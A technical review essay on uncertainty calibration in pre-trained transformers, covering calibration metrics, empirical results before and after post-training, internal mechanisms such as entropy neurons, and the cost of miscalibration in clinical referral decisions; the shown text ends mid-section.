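# Uncertainty calibration in pre-trained transformers, and why their layers do not pass uncertainty on

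## How a transformer produces a confidence, and how calibration is measured

A transformer is a type of neural network that turns a sequence of small units, such as words or patches of an image, into a prediction. Most current language models and many image classifiers are transformers. A transformer also gives a probability that its prediction is right, called its confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often its predictions are right, so 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 should be correct. The two often don't match, which matters when people use the confidence to make decisions, as when a clinic sends a specialist only the slides its model is unsure about.

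*Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) links poor calibration to the lack, in most pre-trained transformers, of a "principled mechanism for uncertainty propagation through their feature transformation stack". The stack is the sequence of blocks that turns the input into the features used for the prediction. To propagate uncertainty, each block would pass the next a distribution over those features, whereas a standard transformer passes a single value for each. Whether the missing mechanism is what makes confidences wrong is an open question, and testing it requires understanding where a confidence comes from and how to evaluate it.

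### From input to confidence

Transformers are usually trained in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a large body of unlabelled text, either by filling in hidden words or by predicting the next one. This yields internal representations that carry over to many tasks, according to the summary of the literature in *HypeLoRA* (Trojan and Gebala, 2026). In fine-tuning, developers add a small output layer and continue training on labelled examples of one task. BERT and RoBERTa, two much-studied language models whose smaller versions have about 110 million parameters, are trained this way.

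A transformer can be fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its input might be "A man plays guitar on a stage" and "A man is performing". A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the embedding layer replaces each token with a vector of learned numbers (768 in the smaller RoBERTa) and adds information about the token's position. The result is a matrix X with one row per token. A vision transformer does the same with square patches of an image.

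X then passes through the blocks. Dao and colleagues test small models with five or seven of them; the smaller BERT has twelve. Each block computes

Z = X + Attention(LN(X))

X′ = Z + MLP(LN(Z))

and hands X′ to the next block as its X.

Attention moves information between tokens. The layer uses learned matrices to compute a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. For each token, it compares the query with the keys of all tokens, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the values. Several such "heads" run in parallel, and another matrix combines their outputs. In the example, the vector for "performing" can take in information from "guitar" and "stage".

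Layer normalization (LN) works on each token's vector alone. It subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift, so that every vector enters the next operation at a comparable size. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, also treats each token separately: it consists of two learned linear maps with a nonlinear function between them. The terms "X +" and "Z +" are skip connections. They add the input of each operation back to its output, so attention and the MLP only supply corrections to a vector that otherwise travels up the stack unchanged. (BERT normalizes after the addition and not before it, but the parts are the same.)

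After the last block, the classification head takes one vector, often that of a special first token, and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score per class. Practitioners call these scores logits. The softmax function turns the scores z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The model's answer is the class with the largest pₖ, and its confidence is the value of that pₖ. Suppose the scores for "follows", "neither" and "contradicts" are 3, 1 and 0. Softmax gives 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the model answers "follows" with confidence 0.84. If all three scores were twice as large, the answer would stay the same and the confidence would rise to 0.98. Softmax outputs are always positive and sum to one, but nothing in the formula ties them to how often the model is right. Temperature scaling, the most common correction, divides all the scores by one number fitted on held-out data.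 A language model that writes text uses the same function, with its whole vocabulary of tokens in place of the three classes.

### Calibration and the expected calibration error

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the definition that most later work uses. Write Y for the true class, Ŷ for the predicted class and P̂ for the confidence. A model is perfectly calibrated if

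P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

Out of 100 predictions with probability 0.7, a calibrated model should get 70 right (Desai and Durrett, 2020, *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*).

This definition covers only the top answer. A stricter version requires the probability of every class to match its frequency. The strictest requires all the class frequencies to match the predicted probabilities among inputs that receive the same full vector of probabilities. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) shows why the difference can matter with a hypothetical diagnosis system that gives 50% to a benign tumour, 10% to an aggressive cancer and 40% to a long list of other conditions. The patient cares about the 10%, but top-answer calibration does not require that figure to be accurate.

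Confidence is a continuous number, so a test set rarely contains two predictions with exactly the same one, and nobody can compute the conditional probability in the definition directly. Researchers therefore sort predictions into bins of similar confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and mean confidence, with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

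Here Bₘ is the set of predictions in bin m, and n is the total number of predictions. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, 60 with confidence 0.95 and 40 with confidence 0.70. It gets 51 of the 60 right (85%) and 28 of the 40 (70%). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0, so ECE = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. Papers often report ECE as a percentage, here 6%. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for the same bins, and a perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal.

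### Proper scoring rules

Two older measures need no bins. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) depends on the probability that the model gave to the true class yᵢ of each input xᵢ:

NLL = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, where yᵢₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ (pᵢₖ − yᵢₖ)²

Lower is better for both the NLL and the Brier score, but papers scale them differently, so reported values can't always be compared directly. Guo and colleagues sum the NLL, while others average it. The Brier formula in Lane's *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) divides by the number of classes. Dao and colleagues omit that division, report the Brier score as a percentage and multiply the NLL by ten.

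Both are proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. For example, if an event has a true probability of 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected squared penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while a forecast of 0.9 has one of 0.25. If the penalty is the absolute difference instead, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.42 and a forecast of 1.0 has one of only 0.30. The absolute difference is therefore not proper, because a forecaster can get a better expected score by exaggerating.

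Training a classifier normally means minimising the NLL, but this often doesn't produce a calibrated model. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) points this out, and adds that proper scores do not measure calibration directly because they mix it with other things. Lane gives the standard decomposition as score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty. Reliability is the miscalibration, resolution is how well the model separates easy cases from hard ones, and uncertainty depends only on the data.

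Miscalibration accounts for less than 4% of the Brier score for the 100 predictions above, when the score uses one squared term per prediction for whether the chosen answer was right. Reliability is 0.6 × 0.10² = 0.006, resolution is 0.0054 and uncertainty is 0.79 × 0.21 = 0.1659, so the Brier score is 0.006 − 0.0054 + 0.1659 = 0.1665. NLL penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, and the nine wrong answers at 0.95 contribute half of its total.

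### Where ECE misleads

A model can have a low ECE and still be useless. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.1 to each of ten equally common classes, whatever the input. It is right one time in ten with confidence 0.1, so its ECE is zero even though it has learned nothing. The proper scores are poor, with an NLL of 2.30 and a Brier score of 0.90, whereas a perfect classifier would get zero on both.

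ECE also depends on the bins. If the model in the running example instead got 34 of the 40 predictions at 0.70 confidence right, it would be underconfident by 0.15 on that group and overconfident by 0.10 on the other. With a separate bin for each group, its ECE would be 0.12. With all the predictions in one bin, the mean confidence and the accuracy would both be 0.85, so the ECE would be zero.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, binning can hide calibration error but never add any. They also measured the effect on an ImageNet image classifier that they had already recalibrated. With 15 bins, the root-mean-square calibration error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed it was at least twice that. With limited data, the estimate is also biased upward, and more so with more bins, because a small bin rarely has exactly the expected share of right answers. *V-ECE*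 (2026) notes that the usual binned estimate is positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. Fifteen bins of equal width were the most popular choice when *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) appeared. That paper found less bias with bins that each hold the same number of predictions. Desai and Durrett, and Trojan and Gebala, use ten bins.

Choosing the right number of bins does not fully solve the problem of estimating calibration error. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) restates a hardness result for yes-or-no predictions: if a model's outputs cover a small interval around some value c, then every estimator of the squared calibration error has a worst-case bias of at least c(1 − c)/2. At c = 0.5 that is 0.125, and more data does not shrink it. The paper's alternative sorts the predictions by confidence and multiplies the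 error of each (outcome minus confidence) by the error of its neighbour. If the model is calibrated, these products average out to zero. In expectation, the result never exceeds the true squared error, and with n predictions it falls short by an amount proportional to 1/n, unless the calibration gap changes erratically from one confidence to the next. It seems reasonable to assume that the gap does not vary this way in real classifiers, and the worst-case bias is probably a better guide to what can be guaranteed about an estimator than to its typical error.

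The choice of calibration measure can change how well a method appears to work. Nixon and colleagues applied histogram binning, a recalibration method that replaces each probability with the observed frequency in its bin, to an ImageNet classifier. ECE fell from 0.067 to 0.015, but the average of the errors computed separately for each class fell only from 0.224 to 0.181. A difference of one percentage point in ECE between two methods is therefore weak evidence on its own, especially when the papers reporting the results bin probabilities differently.

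### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

In many applications, a model can use selective prediction, which means answering only when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise abstaining or deferring to a person. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes a medical system that keeps its most confident predictions and refers the rest.

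Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. In the original example, a threshold of 0.9 gives 60% coverage at 15% risk, and answering everything gives 100% coverage at 21% risk. Coverage at a fixed risk is the largest share of inputs the model can answer without exceeding a chosen error rate. In the example, this is 60% for a limit of 15%. For a limit of 10% it is zero, because no threshold gets the error rate that low.

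Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under it, AURC, is a single summary in which lower is better:

AURC = ∫₀¹ R(c) dc

where R(c) is the selective risk at coverage c. On a finite test set, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains, this is the average of the selective risks at coverages 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. A model that abstains at random has the same risk at every coverage, so its AURC equals its overall error rate.

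AURC depends on the order of the confidences and on nothing else about them. Here are the same 100 answers, 79 right and 21 wrong, with four different sets of confidences attached. (ECE uses ten equal bins, the Brier score has one term per answer as before, and ties in the ordering count as random.)

| Confidences | ECE | NLL | Brier | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 on 60 answers, 0.70 on 40 | 0.06 | 0.540 | 0.167 | 0.164 |
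| 0.85 on the 60, 0.70 on the 40 | 0 | 0.498 | 0.161 | 0.164 |
| 0.79 on all 100 | 0 | 0.514 | 0.166 | 0.210 |
| 0.99 on the right ones, 0.98 on the wrong ones | 0.20 | 0.829 | 0.202 | 0.024 |

Lowering 0.95 to 0.85 makes the model perfectly calibrated but does not improve selective prediction. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.79 also makes it perfectly calibrated, but the confidence can then no longer help decide which answers to defer. The confidences in the last row are badly calibrated but rank every correct answer above every wrong one, so deferring answers below a threshold between 0.98 and 0.99 would catch every mistake. Even the proper scores can mislead here, because both rate the constant 0.79 slightly better than the original confidences, which carry some information about which answers to trust.

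Measured results show the same split. On CIFAR-10, a data set of small images in ten classes, Dao and colleagues report an ECE of 12.5% for a standard vision transformer and 1.9% for SGPA, a variant that treats attention as a Gaussian process (a distribution over functions). SGPA is much better by ECE but worse by AURC, at 8.4% against the standard model's 4.1%. Part of the AURC gap comes from SGPA's lower accuracy, 76% against 84%, because a model with more errors has more risk at every coverage. But SGPA also ranks its answers less well. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, is 82.7%, against 86.4% for the standard model.

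AURC isolates ranking quality only when the models being compared are equally accurate. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that in this case one model's risk-coverage curve is better throughout if and only if its ROC curve, from which AUROC is calculated, is also better throughout. A common correction subtracts the AURC that an ideal ordering of the same answers would reach, but according to *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024), the corrected figure still varies with accuracy. It is therefore safest to read AURC alongside accuracy and AUROC.

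### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

All these measures score a confidence once the correct answer is known, regardless of why the model was unsure. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. If the second sentence of the example were "The man is a professional musician", careful readers might disagree about whether it follows, and more training examples would not resolve the ambiguity. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. A model fine-tuned on English has a lot of it when given Finnish sentences, and more data would reduce it.

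Uncertainty quantification aims to represent and separate these sources. Calibration is a narrower requirement that applies only to the final confidence. Dao and colleagues stress that neither implies the other. A model can produce elaborate uncertainty estimates that do not match its error rate, or its confidence can match its error rate perfectly and still be uninformative, like the constant 0.79 in the table.

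Suppose a developer fine-tunes ten copies of a model for a yes-or-no question, each with a different random seed. On one input, all ten give "yes" a probability of 0.5. On another, five give 0.9 and five give 0.1. The average is 0.5 both times, but the copies disagree only on the second input, and that disagreement is a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Someone who runs only one copy on the second input gets 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the seed, and cannot tell from the softmax output that other copies disagree.

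## How well calibrated pre-trained transformers are, and what inside them produces it

A single network's confidence can still match how often its answers are right, and pre-trained transformers are often calibrated in this sense on inputs that resemble their training data. They can also lose this calibration without any change in architecture, so their layers' failure to pass uncertainty on cannot fully explain poor calibration.

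### Classifiers on familiar and unfamiliar data

Desai and Durrett fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks, then tested each model on held-out examples from the same data set and on a different data set for the same task. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI, then MNLI), spotting paraphrases (questions from Quora, then tweets) and choosing the most plausible of four continuations (SWAG, then HellaSWAG, whose examples exploit statistical biases of pre-trained models). For comparison, they trained DA and ESIM, two much smaller networks without pre-training. The table gives the ECE in per cent on familiar, then unfamiliar data, averaged over five runs.

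| Model | SNLI → MNLI | Quora → Twitter | SWAG → HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 1.0 → 8.8 | 3.4 → 9.8 | 6.0 → 40.4 |
| ESIM | 1.3 → 12.8 | 3.7 → 8.4 | 7.0 → 19.6 |
| BERT | 2.5 → 7.0 | 2.7 → 8.5 | 2.5 → 12.6 |
| RoBERTa | 1.9 → 3.6 | 2.3 → 9.6 | 1.8 → 11.9 |

Both pre-trained models have a calibration error under 3% on familiar data and between about 4% and 13% on unfamiliar data. Pre-training greatly reduces the error on HellaSWAG but doesn't reduce it on the tweets, where ESIM does slightly better than either transformer.

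Whether image classifiers are well calibrated depends on the network. Guo and colleagues (2017) found severe overconfidence, while *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer and colleagues, 2021), which included vision transformers, found well-calibrated models. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) cites both studies as evidence that deep classifiers can be either well or poorly calibrated. A recent survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), still describes significant miscalibration in modern networks, usually as overconfidence.

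Many people now use language models as classifiers without fine-tuning them. In this practice, called in-context learning, they put a few labelled examples in the prompt and read off the probability of each label. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) measured how well calibrated these probabilities are on tasks such as medical question answering, toxicity detection and deciding whether to call a software tool. With randomly chosen examples, the average ECE over eight data sets was 10.2% for Qwen3.5-9B, 20.9% for Gemma-4-E4B and 25.7% for Phi-4-mini. Gemini-2.5-Flash averaged 12.2% over four of them. The error varied widely between data sets. Qwen3.5-9B had an error of 4.9% on one set of product reviews and 16.3% on a test for harmful prompts, and Phi-4-mini had an error of 46.5% on that same test.

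Choosing examples similar to the test input lowered the average for every model, to 18.3% for Phi-4-mini. Adding more examples usually raised accuracy but did not reliably improve calibration. Gemini-2.5-Flash was the only proprietary model in the comparison, partly because commercial interfaces expose few token probabilities. This also makes it hard for outsiders to repeat the measurement on the newest commercial systems.

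### Answers in free text

A model that writes its answer can word it in different ways, such as "Paris" or "It's Paris", and each wording has its own probability. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 0.7, and the prediction counts as right if the correct answer is Paris.

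They applied this to Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions, in more than 650 experiments. Some were base models, which have only been pre-trained, and others had also gone through post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. Each model answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after writing out its reasoning.

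Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. This held even for models with under a billion parameters, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions, however, found that calibration improved with size. Calibration was much less reliable after post-training, and it was poor on the mathematics problems when base models wrote out their reasoning first.

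### Why a deterministic network can be calibrated

Cross-entropy, the standard loss for pre-training and fine-tuning, is the NLL under another name, and the NLL is a proper scoring rule. Take all the inputs on which a classifier has confidence c, and let a be its accuracy on them. Now change the confidence on those inputs to c′ and rescale the probabilities of the other classes so that the total stays at one. The part of the expected loss that depends on c′ is

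L(c′) = −a log c′ − (1 − a) log(1 − c′)

and its slope at the original confidence is

L′(c) = (c − a) / (c(1 − c))

The slope of the loss is zero only if the confidence c equals the accuracy a. If the model is 70% confident and 60% accurate, reducing its confidence to 60% lowers the loss by 0.6 log(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023 per input. So if no such adjustment can improve a model, it is calibrated.

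Nakkiran and colleagues prove this equivalence for any way of grouping answers into classes. The condition is much weaker than having the lowest possible loss, since even the useless ten-class model with an ECE of zero meets it.

This argument does not depend on what happens inside the network. A deterministic function can return a confidence of 0.6 for exactly those inputs on which its answer is right 60% of the time, without computing a distribution over its features.

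The argument depends on training finding the adjustments that would lower the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that it finds the ones that are easy to learn, but they have proved only weaker versions of this claim. The assumption is plausible for the confidence of the top answer, since correcting it requires only one curve that maps old confidences to new ones. The stricter kinds of calibration, which cover the probability of every class at once, would require far more corrections than training could be expected to find.

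Calibration is more complicated for free text, because a model has to change its probabilities from the first token onward to become less confident in an answer such as "Paris". To do that, it needs an estimate of how likely it is to end up with that answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit on top of the model can make the correction if such estimates are available at each point in the answer. They therefore predict that a model will be calibrated where it can easily learn to estimate its own distribution of answers from the question alone.

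A separate experiment supports the idea that cross-entropy teaches probabilities as well as answers. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models to produce random numbers from a named distribution. One version of the training used cross-entropy on individual draws, so no example contained the full distribution. The models' samples moved much closer to the target, even for types of distribution absent from the training set. The experiment did not test whether the models' confidence matches their accuracy.

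Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the image classifiers' overconfidence to when training ends. Developers of image classifiers care about the error rate and often keep training while the loss on held-out data gets worse, whereas developers of language models watch that loss and stop before it rises. The resulting image classifier no longer minimises the loss on new data, so the argument that minimising the loss produces calibration does not apply to it.

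### Where the argument breaks down

Fine-tuning on a small data set also makes models overconfident. A large network can learn to classify all its training examples correctly. Raising its confidence then still lowers the training loss, but increases the loss from each mistake on new data. Trojan and Gebala fine-tuned the larger version of RoBERTa on several language tasks. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 10.4% on the task with 2,500 training examples, 11.1% with 3,700 and 13.6% with 8,500, compared with 3.5% with 67,000 and 7.2% with 105,000.

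This fits the explanation, but the tasks also differ in difficulty, and five tasks are too few to isolate the effect of data size. Training only small low-rank matrices, a method called LoRA, should limit overfitting, yet it lowered the error on three of these tasks and raised it on two, including the smallest. Results on the smallest task varied too much between runs to draw much from that increase. *Phases of Uncertainty* (2025) provides more direct evidence by following a model through training. It reports that calibration can worsen as training proceeds, especially under distribution shift, so the last checkpoint is not always the most reliable.

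The argument does not hold for reinforcement learning, which replaces the loss. Suppose the better answer to a yes-or-no question is right with probability 0.6, and training gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. A model that gives the better answer 60% of the time scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points on average, while one that always gives it scores 0.6. Maximising the reward therefore pushes the model's probability for the better answer toward 1, whereas cross-entropy is lowest when that probability is 0.6.

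Nakkiran and colleagues tested how the training loss affects calibration by comparing three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned with cross-entropy on example conversations, and that fine-tuned version after further training with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, and its objective is not a proper scoring rule. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The test covered only one family of models, but their wider comparison also found many miscalibrated post-trained models, most of them overconfident. They cite earlier sources, including OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, for the finding that reinforcement learning from human feedback often harms calibration on multiple-choice questions.

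The comparison matters for Dao and colleagues' claim because the three versions of Mistral-7B share an architecture. None of them propagates a distribution from block to block, so the lack of propagation can't explain why one is worse calibrated than the others. Researchers have also found ways to correct the miscalibration without changing the architecture. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) traces the overconfidence to changes in both the final probabilities and the intermediate layers, and corrects it with a single temperature fitted against the pre-trained model. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) uses further fine-tuning instead.

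Chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, removes a different condition, that the model can predict its final answer from the question alone. On a hard mathematics problem, it can't do this because it needs the reasoning to reach the answer. In the tests, base models were calibrated on mathematics when they answered at once and underconfident when they reasoned first. The underconfidence arises because the method measures confidence as the share of reasoning chains that end in the most common answer. If 30 of 50 chains end in the same number, the confidence is 0.6, but on simple word problems the most common answer was almost always right. Post-trained models that reasoned first were also underconfident on the simple problems, but they were overconfident on harder ones.

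To test the forecasting condition, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a LoRA add-on to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of answers that the full model would give. They tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 in all three answer styles. Models whose add-on made good forecasts were well calibrated. The bad forecasts and high calibration errors came from chain-of-thought and from the smallest model answering in sentences. Training the add-on does not require the correct answers, so the result does more than restate the calibration measurements. However, it covers only 15 combinations of model size and answer style, from one model family and one data set, and much of the correlation is due to the difference between chain-of-thought and answering directly.

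The best-calibrated setting in these tests is a base model that answers without reasoning. Most users instead encounter assistants that have gone through post-training, and many of these assistants reason before they answer.

Distribution shift can worsen calibration without any change in training, because a model whose loss is hard to lower on one set of inputs may have a loss that is easy to lower on another. RoBERTa's calibration error, for example, rises from 1.8% on SWAG to 11.9% on HellaSWAG. Desai and Durrett reduced the HellaSWAG error to 2.1% with label smoothing, which moves a tenth of the target probability from the correct answer to the others during training, but the error on SWAG rose to 8.8%. Training a model to report about 0.9 when it should be certain makes it underconfident on familiar data. On HellaSWAG this roughly cancelled its overconfidence, so the low error there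 is not evidence that the model recognised unfamiliar inputs.

Nakkiran and colleagues also expect base models to be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because it differs from the distribution the argument assumes. They did not test this prediction.

### Neurons that regulate confidence

The loss is lower when confidence matches accuracy, but the network still needs a way to adjust its confidence. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found one such mechanism in the last block of GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and several other models. They studied individual neurons, which are single entries in the MLP's hidden layer.

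In a language model, the last block's output vector x goes through a final layer normalization before the unembedding matrix W turns it into one score per token. Leaving out the learned scale and shift, the scores are

z = W(x − m) / s

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of x. In GPT-2 Small, x has 768 entries, and roughly the last dozen of the matrix's 768 input directions have almost no effect on the scores. What Stolfo and colleagues call entropy neurons write almost entirely to these directions. They barely change the numerator but make s larger, so all the scores shrink together.

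The model's top answer stays the same, but its confidence falls. With the scores 3, 1 and 0 from the earlier example, doubling s gives 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and confidence drops from 0.84 to 0.63. This has the same effect as temperature scaling, except that the neurons can set a different temperature for every token.

Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism by replacing a neuron's activation with its average and measuring the change in the loss. They then repeated the test while holding s at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, fixing s made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, fixing s removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it.

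In another experiment, the researchers gave GPT-2 Small a 100-token passage twice in a row, so that the model could predict each token in the second copy from the first. They then capped one entropy neuron's activation at its average from the first copy. The entropy of the output, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, fell by up to 70%. Without the cap, the neuron had kept the model from becoming much more confident. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly raised the loss when the model was right and limited it when the model was confidently wrong.

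The researchers also disabled repetition-detecting attention heads in the middle blocks by making them attend only to the first token, and the entropy neuron's activation dropped. Information relevant to confidence can therefore pass from one block to a later one through ordinary features.

A second group, token frequency neurons, moves the output toward or away from the overall token frequencies in the training text. Those frequencies are a sensible guess when the context gives little information about the next token. The experiments with both groups show how a model can adjust its confidence. They measured loss and entropy but not ECE, so they don't show how much these neurons contribute to the model's calibration.

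### Calibration before the last layer

In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) examined several open-weight models layer by layer on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They report a phase in the upper layers that corrects the model's confidence. They also report a direction linked to calibration in the residual stream, the vector that the skip connections carry up the stack for each token. On this account, calibration develops over several layers and does not depend only on the final neurons and output matrix.

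Interventions on the residual stream can also change calibration. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) shifts activations along a learned direction associated with correct answers, which improved accuracy and calibration in all three models tested. Combining signals from several layers gave no useful improvement over using a single layer. Because the intervention also changed the answers, the result does not establish that the direction controls confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar intervention to change the confidence a model states in words, which is separate from its softmax probability.

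A transformer may contain information about its uncertainty without that information changing much of its computation. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* used the Tuned Lens, a tool that converts intermediate vectors into token probabilities, on five models and 12 data sets. The probability of the final answer changed across the layers in largely the same way for certain and uncertain outputs. This is compatible with late layers correcting the confidence, but it gives no sign that the models process an input differently when their output is uncertain.

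### Belief states in a single vector

A single vector can still encode a whole probability distribution. For example, a source might repeat the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a random bit. An observer who joins at a random moment should give each of the three positions probability 1/3. If the next token is 1, it was the fixed 1 with probability 2/3 and the random bit with probability 1/3, since the random bit is 1 only half the time. If another 1 follows, the second 1 must be the random bit, so the next token will be 0.

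These probabilities are the observer's belief state. If η is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is the matrix of probabilities of emitting token x while moving from one hidden state to another, the belief after seeing x is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the probabilities sum to one.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers to predict the next token from sources like this. For a source with three hidden states, they used linear regression to map the transformer's final 64-entry vectors to the correct belief states. These belief states form an intricate fractal, and the mapped vectors closely reproduced it. The match also held when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest.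 When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fractal disappeared. Both checks make it unlikely that the regression alone produced the fractal.

Different belief states can give the same prediction for the next token. In the 0, 1, R example, the chance of a 0 is one half both before any observation and after a 1 and a 0, although one of the three positions is impossible in the second case. Shai and colleagues trained another transformer on a source with 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token prediction. The final layer did not preserve all the distinctions between these states, but the vectors from all layers together did. Distances between the combined vectors matched distances between the true beliefs closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-token predictions poorly (R² = 0.31).

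These regressions show that the information is present. They do not involve changing the activations, so they leave open how the transformer uses it.

### Uncertainty in ordinary features

These findings support a serious objection to having layers pass distributions to each other, which is that a separate variance for every feature might only duplicate what the features already contain. A vector with hundreds of entries has room to encode a distribution, and training with cross-entropy favors this when it improves predictions. The belief-state experiments found such an encoding, and the GPT-2 experiments traced a signal from the middle of the network to a neuron that lowers the network's confidence.

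Some of this carries over to unfamiliar data. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 82% on SWAG to 42% on HellaSWAG. Desai and Durrett's figures imply that its average confidence fell from at least 80% to at most 54%, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. The model's confidence therefore reflected much of the added difficulty, even though its fine-tuning data included no HellaSWAG examples.

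A counterargument is that training teaches a network to represent uncertainty only for inputs like those it saw. Shai and colleagues tested the two transformers on sequences from the same sources as their training data, and the repetition that activates the entropy neuron in GPT-2 is common in ordinary text. Neither result shows what happens on kinds of input not covered in training, where the loss does not correct the network's confidence. RoBERTa's confidence on HellaSWAG, for example, moved in the right direction but not far enough.

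A belief state also covers a different kind of uncertainty from the one in the example of ten fine-tuned copies. It describes what a network has inferred about the current input, given its weights. Each copy could encode such a belief without indicating that the other nine disagree. That disagreement is a sign of epistemic uncertainty and tends to matter most on unfamiliar inputs.

The reply is convincing about distribution shift, but it does not support the broader claim that pre-trained transformers are miscalibrated because their layers do not pass uncertainty on. Base models do not pass it on, yet they are often well calibrated, and post-training can make them poorly calibrated without changing the architecture. The case for passing distributions through the layers is therefore strongest for inputs unlike the training data. Even for those inputs, a network has to learn its variances from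 the same limited data as its features, so the variances answer the objection only if they produce better confidences in tests.

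## What miscalibration costs in a risk-sensitive decision

Whether a wrong confidence does harm depends on the decision someone bases on it. Suppose a screening clinic has a model that estimates each patient's probability of having a disease, and staff refer the patient to a specialist if the probability is high enough. How high it needs to be depends on how bad it is to miss a sick patient compared with referring a healthy one.

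### From costs to a threshold

Let p be the probability that a patient has the disease, c_FN the cost of missing it (a false negative) and c_FP the cost of a needless referral (a false positive). Correct decisions cost nothing. Referring the patient then has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_FP, and not referring has one of p·c_FN. Referral is cheaper when (1 − p)c_FP < p·c_FN, which rearranges to

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

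The rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) works for any number of classes. It assigns a cost to each pair of predicted and true classes, then chooses the prediction with the lowest expected cost.

If a missed disease carries a loss of 19 and a needless referral a loss of 1, the threshold for referral is 1/20 = 0.05. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.03 to a group of patients, 10% of whom have the disease. The clinic refers none of them, and the average loss per patient is 0.10 × 19 = 1.9. Referring them all would have made it 0.90 × 1 = 0.9. Over 1,000 such patients, the clinic misses 100 cases to avoid 900 needless referrals, and its total loss is 1,000 higher than if it had referred everyone.

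The model's top answer for these patients is "healthy", which is right 90% of the time, and its confidence of 0.97 is only 0.07 too high. The error is expensive because the threshold lies between 0.03 and 0.10. If the true rate is q and the threshold is t, a decision on the wrong side of the threshold costs an extra

(c_FP + c_FN) · |q − t|

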